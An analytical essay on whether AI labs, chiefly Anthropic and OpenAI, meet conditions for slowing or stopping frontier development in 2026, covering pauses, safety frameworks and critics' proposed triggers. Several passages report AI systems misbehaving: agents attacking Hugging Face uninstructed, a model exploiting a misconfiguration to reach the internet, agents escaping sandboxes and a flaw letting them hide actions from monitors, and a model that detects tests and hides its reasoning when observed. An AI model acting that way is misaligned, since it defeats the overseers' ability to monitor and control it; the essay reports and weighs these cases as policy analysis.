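Terry wrote the next day that his proposals had met "a chilly reception outside Anthropic". Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) reported that some safety experts thought the proposals would not stop the most dangerous advances, and that Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders wanted to ban superintelligence altogether. Stanton's *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (2026) noted that the Democrats, who were more open to regulation, would take control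 of both houses of Congress in January. After only a few days of reaction, it is too early to tell whether Congress will act. If it does, much of the credit could reasonably go to the midterm voters and the summer's incidents as well as to Anthropic.

### What to conclude if influence is weak

When Karnofsky explained Anthropic's new policy in February 2026, he wrote that "sufficient regulation isn't looking likely". Another Anthropic employee said during the same debate that the original policy had depended on voluntary commitments turning into regulation, and that this was now extremely unlikely. The elections may have made their pessimism out of date, but it was the view inside the company when it dropped the pause pledge.

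Williams and Freund inferred that if companies cannot slow down alone and only regulation can solve that problem, Anthropic should lobby harder for regulation. They thought it was doing less than its own reasoning called for. The October draft supports their criticism, but the November proposals partly address it.

Anthropic's statements also affect what is politically possible. Amodei wrote in November that stopping or pausing AI development is "both infeasible and undesirable". If legislators listen to him, the statement makes a pause less feasible, and if they don't, Anthropic has less influence than its justification requires. Anthropic cannot claim that its position lets it change politics while treating political will as something it only observes.

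People who agree that Anthropic's influence is weak can still draw opposite conclusions. A critic can say that the influence argument has expired because years at the frontier have given the lab too little influence on policy. A defender can say that the lab is needed all the more because, without strict laws, only a careful developer's own choices protect the public from a dangerous model.

The defender's reply replaces the influence argument with the replacement argument, and the defender should give evidence for it. In the illustrative formula, the lab's net benefit started at +0.3 points and fell to zero when the lab lost all influence. Without influence, it would return to +0.3 only if the gap between the rival's risk and the lab's widened from 2 points to 3.5. So the defender has to show that rivals have become much less careful relative to Anthropic. But the spread of safety frameworks,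 which Anthropic counts as a success, should have narrowed that gap. If the gap fell to 1.5 points and the lab had no influence over government, the net benefit would be −0.1.

Both sides can also find support in any outcome:

| What Congress does | Reading that favours staying | Reading that favours expiry |
|---|---|---|
| Passes a strict law | Influence worked, so the lab should keep it | The law restrains careless rivals, so a careful one matters less |
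| Passes a weak law | The lab won something and can ask for more | The lab settled for rules that suited it |
| Passes nothing | Without rules, a careful lab matters more | The lab's influence was too small to justify the risk |

A simple probability calculation shows why it is wrong to accept every reading in the middle column. Suppose someone is 60% confident that Anthropic has substantial influence, and thinks a strict federal law by the end of 2027 has a 40% chance with that influence and a 20% chance without it. Their confidence should rise to 75% if the law passes and fall to about 53% if it doesn't. Anyone who would count the law as evidence of influence must therefore count its absence as some evidence against influence. The numbers are invented, but this holds for any numbers that make the law more likely with influence than without it.

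The fall is small because Congress often fails to act even when influential people want it to. A trigger would therefore have to combine several results over several years, so that one failed bill does not end the argument. Whether Anthropic passed would also depend on the trigger's wording. Suppose that in 2023 Anthropic had promised to justify its frontier work again unless at least two American states had passed AI safety laws by the end of 2026. It would have passed that test comfortably. If the test had instead been a federal law requiring outside testing, Anthropic would almost certainly have failed, since Congress had passed no such law by early December. Either test would have been reasonable in 2023, but anyone choosing between them now already knows which one Anthropic would pass.

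## The training delays of 2026 set against the labs' stated conditions

Amodei wants a law that would block new models whose safeguards have not kept pace. Congress had passed no such law by early December 2026, but Anthropic and OpenAI each held back training or releases during the year. If a lab delays because a rule it published earlier required it to, outsiders can expect the rule to work again. Otherwise, they learn only what its managers were willing to do at the time.

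| When (2026) | Lab | What it held back | Did a published rule require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June | Anthropic | Release of Mythos | None known |
| August | OpenAI | Some training of its latest models, and its largest planned run | Partly |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | Possibly |
| From 28 September | OpenAI | Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | No |
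| Autumn | Anthropic | General release of some newer models | Possibly |
| November to at least January | Anthropic | Pretraining of its next model | No |

In June, Anthropic argued in *When AI builds itself*, an essay on AI systems that develop their successors, that a pause would need several leading labs to take part and a way to verify that they had. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* repeats a complaint made at the time, that Anthropic would never have to keep a pledge to pause on those terms because one rival would always refuse. In the months that followed, both labs stopped alone, although neither had a reason to by the June standard.

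### OpenAI's pauses in August and September

OpenAI's August pause came closest to following a rule written beforehand. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the High level needs adequate safeguards before release. A model at the Critical level, which could create unprecedented ways of causing severe harm, also needs them during development.

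On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-6 Astra, its next flagship model, had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused training on Astra for a little more than two weeks, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic's Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and dated the restart of its largest run to 28 August. OpenAI's framework called for safeguards rather than a pause, but a lab whose safeguards are not ready can comply only by waiting. OpenAI also paused before it was sure that Astra had reached the Critical level, which was earlier than the framework's wording required.

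The rule was much less useful for deciding when the caution could end. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that safety testers found Astra could tell about half the time that it was in a test, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when they told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Rodriguez adds that the 2025 framework lets OpenAI relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Nothing suggests that OpenAI used this clause in August.

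In September, OpenAI halted training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. If that model was at the Critical level, its escape suggested that the safeguards required during development had fallen short, so OpenAI would have had a reason to stop under the framework.

The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* quotes OpenAI's statement that it ended the pause on 1 October, resuming reinforcement learning (the stage in which a model learns from rewards for completing tasks) and internal use of its frontier models. OpenAI disclosed this only on 23 October. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* dates the incident to 2 September, which does not fit an 11-day pause. The Press Trust of India gave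 20 September at the time, so NDTV's date is probably a misprint of 20 September.

During the pause, OpenAI had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments. They succeeded, using previously unknown flaws in open-source software and badly configured services to move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and barred internet access during frontier training. It said it had found no route that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors.

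The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that METR and another evaluator, Redwood Research, had found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems during a pilot review earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitors. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched everything affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. OpenAI therefore resumed training on its own judgment that its defences were good enough.

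On 28 September, while training was still on hold, OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI's researchers had raised safety concerns, and the company said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI's 2025 framework set thresholds for biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not for unauthorised behaviour. It listed long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards as "Research Categories" for which OpenAI was still developing tests. OpenAI therefore did more than its published thresholds required, and they would not require it to do the same again.

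Altman acknowledged part of this gap in September. In The Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*, he said that the older frameworks had focused on deploying finished models, and that OpenAI now prepares a "safety case", a reasoned argument that a risk is under control, before any frontier reinforcement learning run that it expects to raise capabilities meaningfully. The Tribune's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAIs Sam Altman* reports that he told the UN Security Council that developers should not train systems without a strong case that they would remain under human control. A condition on training is better placed than one on deployment, because both of OpenAI's pauses came during development. But OpenAI writes the safety case, and Altman named no outsider who could reject it.

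### Amodei's two essays

Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (12 September 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because, in July, a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without instructions to do so. He thought that within 6 to 12 months a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might be able to take over the internet with a persistent network of hijacked computers.

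Amodei's plan had three steps: admitting outside evaluators, coordination among companies in democratic countries, and coordination among governments worldwide. Anthropic committed itself only to admitting the evaluators. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) noted that the company had agreed only to be watched, while any real slowing depended on others. Amodei said that competitors would need an American antitrust exemption to discuss a common pace. Altman thought labs could begin giving the public more assurance without one.

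Amodei also explained his low opinion of the 2023 proposal for a pause. He questioned what labs would have done with the extra time, because models were then too weak to act as agents or to deceive anyone in a significant way. He compared studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He argued that researchers can learn far more from current models.

That amounts to a condition for slowing down, which is that models must be capable enough to study before extra time becomes valuable. The condition is sensible, but Amodei stated it only when he believed it was already met. It also leaves out public deliberation, a use of time he mentions soon afterwards. Legislators could have used an extra year in 2023 too, whatever models could do then.

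In the second essay, on 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, for its next model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay was to last at least six weeks, from November to January, so that Anthropic could improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights. Amodei wrote that the delay was not a response to an incident or to any credible concern that one had occurred.

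Anthropic used the time for safety and security work. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company had already moved dozens of technical staff to this work and was moving more than 100 others. It also set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and had fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

No rule published beforehand required the delay. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had "recently decided" to require a higher standard of alignment and security than it then had, so it introduced the standard and the delay together. His announcement does not describe the standard. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* adds that Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied with its progress by January. The delay therefore has a review date, but whether it is extended depends on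 Anthropic's own judgment.

Anthropic waited without an incident to prompt it, which counts partly in its favour. OpenAI stopped in September because something had visibly gone wrong, and most companies would stop then. Acting earlier takes more caution. But outsiders can examine an incident, and without one they have little evidence for predicting what would make Anthropic wait again.

In September Amodei had hoped to gain "an extra year or two" before models reached critical levels of capability. Gaining one year would take about nine six-week delays, and the industry as a whole would gain that time only if the other leading labs also waited.

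### Whether the lead test applied

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promises to delay if it has a significant lead, but that promise did not apply. It requires clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, and Amodei wrote that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic may not even have been in front, since a Google model reportedly led one capability index in November.

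Another part of the test may be closer to being met. In November, at Anthropic's invitation, METR reviewed the company's internal data and interviewed staff. The Associated Press reports that METR estimated Anthropic was improving its models on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed AI's own help explained much of the change. The policy's threshold for automated AI research is a doubling, so this estimate is close to it. But the estimate is narrower than the threshold, because much of research is working out what the task is, and Anthropic is not known to have declared the threshold crossed. If it did, whether it had to delay would depend largely on its lead.

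At 15 index points a year, a six-week delay amounts to about 1.7 points. Anthropic lost nearly half its lead if it was three months ahead, or fell further back if it was behind Google. It paused alone nine months after dropping its pledge to pause, which suggests that it can tolerate a short delay. It could promise a delay of this length in advance, whatever its rivals are doing.

Anthropic says it had already given up part of a lead out of caution. Tech Trenches reports that Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held back Mythos from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". If so, this is the best example from 2026 of the lead argument working as a careful lab would hope. It also gives a rough idea of how much of a lead Anthropic could give up. But in his November essay, Amodei describes giving up parts of a lead as choices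 the company made for its mission rather than duties under its policy, so they set no minimum for next time.

Amodei wrote that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, and he rejects stopping partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build advanced AI first. If the lead is that large, a six-week pause by every American lab would use about a ninth to a quarter of it, leaving room for a longer joint delay than anyone attempted in 2026. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows and the danger manageable. Amodei's estimate could also be too generous, since Chinese labs might steal model weights during a pause. Improving security first, as Anthropic says it is doing, is a reasonable answer to that risk.

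### Whether anyone can check the delay

Tech Trenches points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date, and outsiders may not see the new one either. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining other models and would have used its computers for later stages of training anyway. Another replied that a false claim this public would probably prompt a whistleblower to come forward.

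The best evidence that the delay is real comes from Anthropic's share sale. According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic disclosed in its filing of 26 October that it had recently chosen to delay pretraining "for more than a month". A false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, so even Tech Trenches, a critic, believes that Anthropic delayed something. The filing listed the delay as a business risk five weeks before Amodei presented it as a safety measure.

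The cost of the delay is harder to judge. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and updated its Fable and Mythos models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading, so postponing the training run did not interrupt current sales. Holding back some newer models probably cost more in the short term. Tech Trenches says Anthropic is waiting for better misuse classifiers, the filters that detect dangerous requests. The Responsible Scaling Policy already requires such filters, so this may be the only Anthropic delay based on a published rule. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, but index funds had to buy the stock that day, so the rise is weak evidence of what investors thought of the six-week delay.

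Anthropic already has embedded evaluators who could settle the question. Amodei gave them the job of verifying that the company keeps its safety commitments, and they could confirm when it had planned to start pretraining, when it did start, and how it used its staff and chips in between. They would need access to the relevant schedules, though, and thezvi notes that labs have so far given evaluators less than the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

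### Waiting periods and capability thresholds

Anthropic waits 14 days before a new model may help improve its successors, except for work on alignment, security and safety. The law Amodei wants would require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

How much time a wait adds depends on how much the new model would have helped. Suppose that research goes s times as fast with the new model as with the old one, and the wait lasts w days. In those w days the lab does work that would have taken w/s days with the new model, so:

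time added = w × (1 − 1/s)

| Speed-up from the new model | 14-day wait | 60-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times | 3 days | 12 days | 18 days |
| 2 times | 7 days | 30 days | 45 days |
| 5 times | 11 days | 48 days | 72 days |

The rule barely slows a lab's research while AI contributes little to it, and slows it more as AI takes over the work, so nobody has to measure how automated the research has become. It also limits how often each new model can help build the next. With a 14-day wait, this could happen at most 26 times a year, against six with a 60-day wait and four with a 90-day wait. A frontier model currently takes far longer than 14 days to build, so Anthropic's 14-day version would matter mainly if development became extremely fast.

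The exemption is the weak point because Anthropic is improving its reinforcement learning environments to make models better aligned, and this probably makes them more capable too. If the company may use a new model on that work from the first day, the exemption could allow much of the speed-up. A usable rule would specify how to classify work that improves both alignment and capabilities, and would let an evaluator inspect the logs.

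OpenAI's proposal limits capability rather than time. On 22 November its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested that developers agree on common limits and not cross them until their ability to monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. His main indicator was perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next token, or piece of text (lower is better).

The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's perplexity readings on a logarithmic scale. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. OpenAI began solving open mathematics problems with a model at about 0.76, and it expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. If these are natural logarithms, 0.76 corresponds to a perplexity of 2.1, meaning that the average uncertainty about the next token equals that of a choice between 2.1 equally likely options.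 The top of the 0.68 to 0.70 range is only 0.06 below that model's score, a smaller step than the 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4.

Perplexity has an advantage over most safety tests because developers can measure it throughout pretraining, before a model can act, and it does not depend on the model being unaware of a test, which was the problem with Astra. But Pachocki admits several weaknesses. Labs use different data, and OpenAI's figures come from its own internal code, so rivals cannot compare their models directly. Perplexity also does not correspond to particular abilities. Teaching a model to reason step by step makes it more capable without lowering its perplexity, so a lab could stay within a perplexity limit while its models became much more dangerous. This is presumably why he wanted other measurements too.

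Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki* notes that he specified neither the first limit nor when it would take effect. His example of a milestone was a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading a model's written reasoning, but he did not say how well the successor would have to work. No other developer was reported to have agreed. The proposal has a promising indicator and a kind of consequence, but it still needs a trigger and someone to judge whether it has been met.

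### Slowing down and giving up

All these measures set conditions for slowing down. The lab is still expected to continue once the wait is over or the safeguard works, so its reason for building frontier AI stays the same. Altman wrote in September that "pacing" did not mean "stopping", and Amodei rejected a full stop in both essays.

Amodei's November essay gives three reasons for that rejection: authoritarian states must not build AI first, the benefits are great, and AI can be built safely. The first could lapse if China joined a verifiable agreement, which is the aim of his plan. The benefits, as in OpenAI's 2023 argument, would never lapse as a reason to continue. He promised to stop only if he no longer believed AI could be built safely, and did not specify what evidence would change his mind. thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause that included all the relevant parties.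 If he would, the premise about China is the one that matters, and Anthropic could write an expiry condition around it. Otherwise, his case for building AI would still hold under a global agreement.

The commenter RogerDearnaley defends Anthropic's position with illustrative numbers. If AI has an 80% chance of going well when Anthropic builds it quickly and only 60% when someone else does, stopping alone is a bad bet. But the full 20-point advantage applies only if Anthropic is certain to build the decisive model. If its chance of doing so is one in five, staying in the race gains 4 percentage points, minus any harm its presence does by adding to the race.

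The delays are also evidence about that 20-point gap. OpenAI paused twice, shelved a model and proposed limits on its own progress, which is more than the replacement argument would lead one to expect from a careless rival. But its agents caused the most serious incident of the year, and it released Astra even though testers could not vouch for it. Anyone who relies on the replacement argument should explain how careful they think OpenAI is, and whether its conduct in 2026 changed their estimate.

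Of the labs, OpenAI came closest to stating a condition for ending the enterprise. NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026) reports that OpenAI said on 30 November it would rather give up on superintelligence than build it if that meant losing human control over the future. It thought every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment. Altman had written in September that there was "no reason any of us should come to work" if labs could not assure the public that they would act responsibly.

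OpenAI did not say what would count as surrendering control or who would decide that it was about to happen. It can therefore keep building more capable systems as long as it believes it will stay in control. The commitment is also hard to reconcile with the case Altman made to Musk in 2015, that AI was coming anyway. A lab willing to forgo superintelligence has to accept that a rival might build it. In the same statement, OpenAI complained that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, and that its September pause had come at a "real competitive cost". It did not say whether it would still hold back if a rival that had made no such promise were about to build superintelligence.

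## Conditions set by critics and employees

OpenAI did not say what would count as losing human control. Critics of the labs often complain about this kind of vagueness, but they can be vague too. Someone who thinks Anthropic should not exist ought to be able to say what would change their mind, ideally before the events they will judge. Employees face a similar question about what would make them leave.

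### Critics who reject the argument outright

Mikhail Samin campaigns against the race to build superhuman AI. In *Mikhail Samin's Shortform*, a page of short posts on the forum LessWrong, he writes that dozens of people who would refuse to make models more capable at OpenAI or Google DeepMind do that work at Anthropic. He says they do it because they think the world is better off with Anthropic at the frontier, and he tells them they are mistaken.

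Some people who argued on his page relied on the comparison with murder, so their objection did not depend on any premise about rivals that could turn out false. A defender of Anthropic answered that ordinary morality allows exceptions, for example when people consent to a risk. He proposed another exception for someone who can make a likely disaster less likely, even after allowing for their own bias. His opponent replied that people predict consequences badly, so a rule is most useful when somebody has a clever reason to break it.

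The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* describes an open letter of October 2025, with more than 50,000 signatories by then, that called for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would stay in place until there was "broad scientific consensus" that developers would build it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". Meeting these conditions would end a prohibition, whereas expiry conditions usually end a permission. The letter sets no numerical thresholds, but surveys of scientists and the public could supply them. The ban would cover every developer, so no lab could claim an exemption by citing competition from a rival.

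An appeal on Samin's page calls it "ordinary professional ethics" to stop shipping the most advanced models if colleagues, including the chief executive, put a double-digit chance on the technology causing human extinction. The condition depends on what a lab's own leaders say, with a threshold of 10%. Amodei had already spoken of a risk of "maybe 10% or 20%" that things would go wrong, so the condition was already met if "wrong" meant extinction and close to being met if it did not.

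A condition based on a lab's own risk estimate is easy to check but a poor trigger. The lab could avoid it by lowering its estimate or no longer publishing one, so the condition would penalize the most candid executives. Amodei's figure also covers AI built by anyone, so it might stay above 10% even if Anthropic closed, and it can't show whether Anthropic raises or lowers the risk.

### The demand for an alternative

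Defenders of Anthropic asked its critics to do more than condemn it. One told them to produce a model "with numbers" showing that supporting Anthropic was a bad bet, or admit they were confused. Another said a specific alternative to the status quo would be easier to argue with.

The first demand is fair to someone who says that Anthropic makes extinction more likely, since that is a claim about probabilities, but it is irrelevant to someone who thinks it is wrong to impose the risk at all. One critic suggested asking instead how people would react if they understood what the labs were doing, and predicted worldwide riots. A defender asked whether the same reasoning would have led one to expect riots against the creators of nuclear weapons.

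As an alternative, the critics wanted no lab to build such systems, and one pointed out that governments could ban training runs above a certain size. Another estimated that if just Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind stopped, advanced AI would be delayed by five to ten years. He argued that most other developers follow these three, and that rivals put vast resources into training models to reason step by step only after OpenAI released o1, its first such model.

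The replacement argument depends on that estimate, which conflicts with Amodei's view that American labs are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Both could be right if a follower stays six months behind while it has someone to copy, then slows down sharply when the leader stops. One test would be to count how often developers outside the top three have been first to introduce an important training method. If they rarely have, a joint halt by the three would gain much more time than the current gap suggests, though a halt by Anthropic alone would leave two leaders to copy.

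### Critics who accept the argument on conditions

Around the start of 2025, Evan Hubinger, whose team at Anthropic looks for mistakes in the company's approach to safety, asked in *evhub's Shortform* what Anthropic should do differently. He added that "Anthropic should just shut down" would not be very useful to him because he had heard it before.

One commenter replied that Anthropic could justify its existence only if it earned each advance of the frontier through substantial progress on technical safety, on making people take the risk seriously, and on support for regulation. This condition has good review dates, because each new frontier model would raise the question again. But the commenter did not say how much progress was substantial, and had already decided that Anthropic was failing.

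Another critic wrote that if Anthropic could not exist without pushing the frontier, closing it would probably be a good thing. The critic put the chance that Anthropic had to push the frontier to do its safety research at less than 50%, and guessed that a model 25% worse would not be much less profitable. Since then, the top place on Epoch's index has changed hands often and the leading labs have survived periods behind, which gives the critic's view some support. A permanent 25% gap might be much harder to survive, though, because customers could switch to a better product.

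The critic also limited the verdict to "the current level of investment in AI alignment research", meaning research on making AI systems do what people intend. The verdict could therefore change if Anthropic paid for most of the world's alignment work. A defender on Samin's page used rough figures to argue that the verdict was already wrong. He put yearly spending at $200 billion on capabilities and $0.1 billion on safety. He thought it very unlikely that humanity would survive at those levels but not if capabilities spending rose 5% to $210 billion and safety spending rose tenfold to $1 billion. His argument assumes that rivals do not spend more in response to a new competitor and that money is what safety research lacks. Another participant doubted the second assumption because decades of work had not solved the problem.

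A third critic guessed that if an average AI company does 100 units of harm per dollar, Anthropic does 75. That sounds like a concession, but it sets a demanding test. Let d be the share of each Anthropic dollar that would otherwise have gone to an average rival:

net effect per dollar = 100 × d − 75

On these figures, Anthropic does good only if more than three-quarters of its money would otherwise have paid for the same kind of work elsewhere (d above 0.75). If half would have, each dollar does 25 units of harm, even though Anthropic is the better company. The harm figures are guesses, but d depends on what investors would otherwise have done, and the banks and funds that bought Anthropic's shares could say what they would have bought instead.

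Hubinger's commenters also left a list of requests that readers can now compare with what Anthropic did.

| Request, around the start of 2025 | What Anthropic had done by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Give outside evaluators more access | Agreed to admit them in September 2026; METR reviewed its internal data in November |
| Support safety regulation | Backed laws in three states, then circulated a federal draft that would have overridden them |
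| Explain its early commitments about the frontier | Gave no clear public account |
| Call on policymakers to stop, delay or hinder AGI | Called for a slower pace and rejected a stop |

The result is mixed, and the first change followed incidents that would probably have prompted it even without the requests. Nobody who made the requests said how many Anthropic had to grant, so critics and defenders can both claim the list supports them.

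Two other comments came closer to finding what RAND calls a load-bearing assumption. One commenter thought Anthropic acts as though its models are quite unlikely, perhaps 3%, to be scheming, which means secretly pursuing aims their developers would reject. The commenter wrote that serious evidence against this might substantially change the company's approach. Another doubted that Hubinger's team would challenge the beliefs behind Anthropic's strategy. This commenter's examples of a real challenge included showing that interpretability methods fail on models trained to scheme, and that AI systems doing alignment research make subtle mistakes that are hard to catch. Anthropic's own researchers could run both experiments and announce beforehand what result would count against the strategy.

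### A premise that may have failed before Anthropic existed

One critic argues that the founders' case was wrong from the start. Before they left OpenAI, Dario Amodei and several future colleagues led the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3. In January 2020 they published "scaling laws", which describe how a language model improves with more data, computing power and parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it). According to the critic, one reason they gave for this work was that another company would soon have done the same.

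The critic tests this premise against rivals' behavior, using reporting by the journalist Karen Hao. After GPT-3 appeared in 2020, Google's head of AI research, Jeff Dean, urged colleagues to combine their computing power to train one giant model. Google's leaders did not agree until ChatGPT alarmed them more than two years later. Chinese companies also held back until ChatGPT showed that such models could make money. The critic guesses that OpenAI's existence brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years.

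This is better evidence than most in the debate because it concerns what companies did with their money when they had the chance. But it is weaker against Anthropic than against the founders' earlier work. By 2021 GPT-3 was public and OpenAI was going to build its successor with or without the founders, so a premise that was false in 2019 could have become true, partly through their own efforts. DeepMind had also begun to put more resources into large language models after GPT-3 and might have closed some of the gap.

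Paul Christiano, who worked with Amodei at OpenAI and later served as a trustee of Anthropic, has defended the early scaling with the overhang argument. He estimates that avoiding a stock of unused chips did more good than all the extra safety research a delay would have allowed. The critic answers that buying chips makes manufacturers produce more of them.

The critic also holds that the early speed-up was too large for anything Anthropic did later to make up for it. New evidence could still change this verdict, such as internal documents showing that Google had been about to scale up in 2020. But nothing Anthropic does now could change it, so the critic sets no condition that the company could meet.

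### The employees' letter

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes Altman as saying, after the attack on Hugging Face, that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" to give society time to adapt. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, employees of the frontier labs published the letter "Pacing the Frontier". Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported that the signatories included senior executives.

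The signatories warned that AI research might soon be automated and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing that progress, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* added that the signatories disagreed with one another.

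*Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, by thezvi, reproduces the letter along with comments by OpenAI employees, who held different views on slowing down. Micah Carroll thought the world might urgently want a slowdown or even an indefinite ban. Vie McCoy opposed stopping. Dean Ball did not know whether or when a slower pace would be necessary, but thought it negligent to have no plan for one.

The letter, like an if-then commitment, appealed to people who disagree about the danger, but it did not specify a trigger. Xerxes Dotiwalla of Google came closest to supplying one. He wrote that developers can test whether an AI behaves well but not whether it will go on behaving well "when it matters", and that the world needs the option of a coordinated slowdown until they can test for that. To complete this condition, he would have to say what passing such a test involves.

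Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that superhuman AI would probably be fatal, thought the letter was too soft. He said that if experts disagreed about whether a bridge had a 2–20% or a 90% chance of collapse, officials would close it at once. He also complained that "emerging risks" could mean either models hacking companies or AI replacing humanity. thezvi agreed that the wording was ambiguous but thought that getting so many signatures required ambiguity.

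The anonymous signatures show how hard it is for employees to speak openly. *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026), a copy of the list saved on the day of publication, has 1,134 signatories, 533 of whom worked at Anthropic. Nearly a quarter (267) signed anonymously, although the request was mild and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed it. thezvi quotes an estimate, based on LinkedIn headcounts, that the signatories made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google's AI staff.

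The employees asked for a reliable way to slow every lab down, which would undermine the replacement argument and could end their employers' justification. But the letter did not commit them, or the executives who signed it, to any action if that justification ended.

The letter and the hacking incident led some outside observers to revise their views. Before the attack on Hugging Face, thezvi opposed forcing labs to slow down because he thought it was premature, although he wanted any lab that failed proper safety tests to stop training. Afterwards he thought OpenAI might already need to halt. He described his earlier position only after the attack, so readers have to trust his memory or search his old posts. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo had already published his probabilities for several broad outcomes. He marked his changes beside the old figures, so readers can see how far his estimates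 moved, though he called them guesses.

### What would make an employee leave

Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had spent almost seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, joined Anthropic in late 2025 to help design Claude's character. In an essay published before he started, he wrote that being unable to do roughly the public writing he wanted would give him a strong reason to leave. He said he would also leave if he concluded that joining had been a mistake. To keep that choice open, he planned to arrange his finances so that he could comfortably lose both the job and the value of his shares.

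Carlsmith's condition about writing is unusually good because he can judge it himself, it is observable, and he published it in advance. But it does not test whether Anthropic should exist. Carlsmith thought, with less confidence than he would like, that the company did more good than harm, and that this question was "not a decisive crux" for working there. He might stay at a lab he thought harmful if his own work there was useful. Outsiders therefore can't treat safety researchers staying at Anthropic as evidence that its premises still hold.

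Carlsmith stated the premise much more clearly than his employer did. He wrote that the benefits of advanced AI do not currently justify the risk of building superintelligence, and that the only viable justification was that someone else might build it anyway. Amodei also counts AI's great benefits as a reason not to stop, so the two would disagree about what a reliable global agreement should mean for Anthropic.

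Carlsmith also thought a time might come when Anthropic should drop out of the race alone and turn to advocacy or to safety research that it gives away. He wished he were more confident that it would do so. A commenter asked what conditions would make dropping out a good idea, which the essay had left open. Another asked whether investors would replace Amodei if he tried. According to one reply, the Long-Term Benefit Trust controlled three of five board seats in late 2024, but a large enough majority of shareholders might change the trust first.

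Another participant in these debates supported capabilities work at Anthropic but put about a 25% chance on its being a horrible mistake. At those odds, the work is worth doing only if the harm if it is a mistake is less than three times the benefit if it isn't. To raise the doubt to 50%, the person would need evidence that is three times as likely if the work is a mistake as if it isn't. Anthropic's models breaking into outside systems during tests might not qualify, since careful labs can have accidents too. Anyone with a similar doubt could usefully write down now what evidence would qualify.

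Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, signed the July letter and resigned about six weeks later, warning that AI could kill everyone. NDTV reported that he left before his equity had vested, which makes his protest more credible because it cost him money. But he apparently hadn't published beforehand what would make him leave. As with Rotblat, outsiders can't tell from the resignation alone whether a premise failed that summer or he had doubted it for years.

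### Whether these conditions are easier to test than the labs' own

| Position | Indicator | Trigger | Written before the events it judges? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risking extinction is always wrong | None | None | Not applicable |
| Stop shipping if leaders see a high risk of extinction | Leaders' own estimates | 10% | No |
| Ban superintelligence until it is safe and wanted | Opinion among scientists and the public | "Broad" consensus and "strong" buy-in | Yes |
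| Anthropic must earn each frontier advance | Progress on safety, candour and regulation | A new frontier model without "substantial" progress | Only for later models |
| Anthropic should close if it cannot lag behind | Its finances when behind | It cannot survive | Yes |
| Early scaling was not inevitable | Rivals' investment before ChatGPT | None | No |
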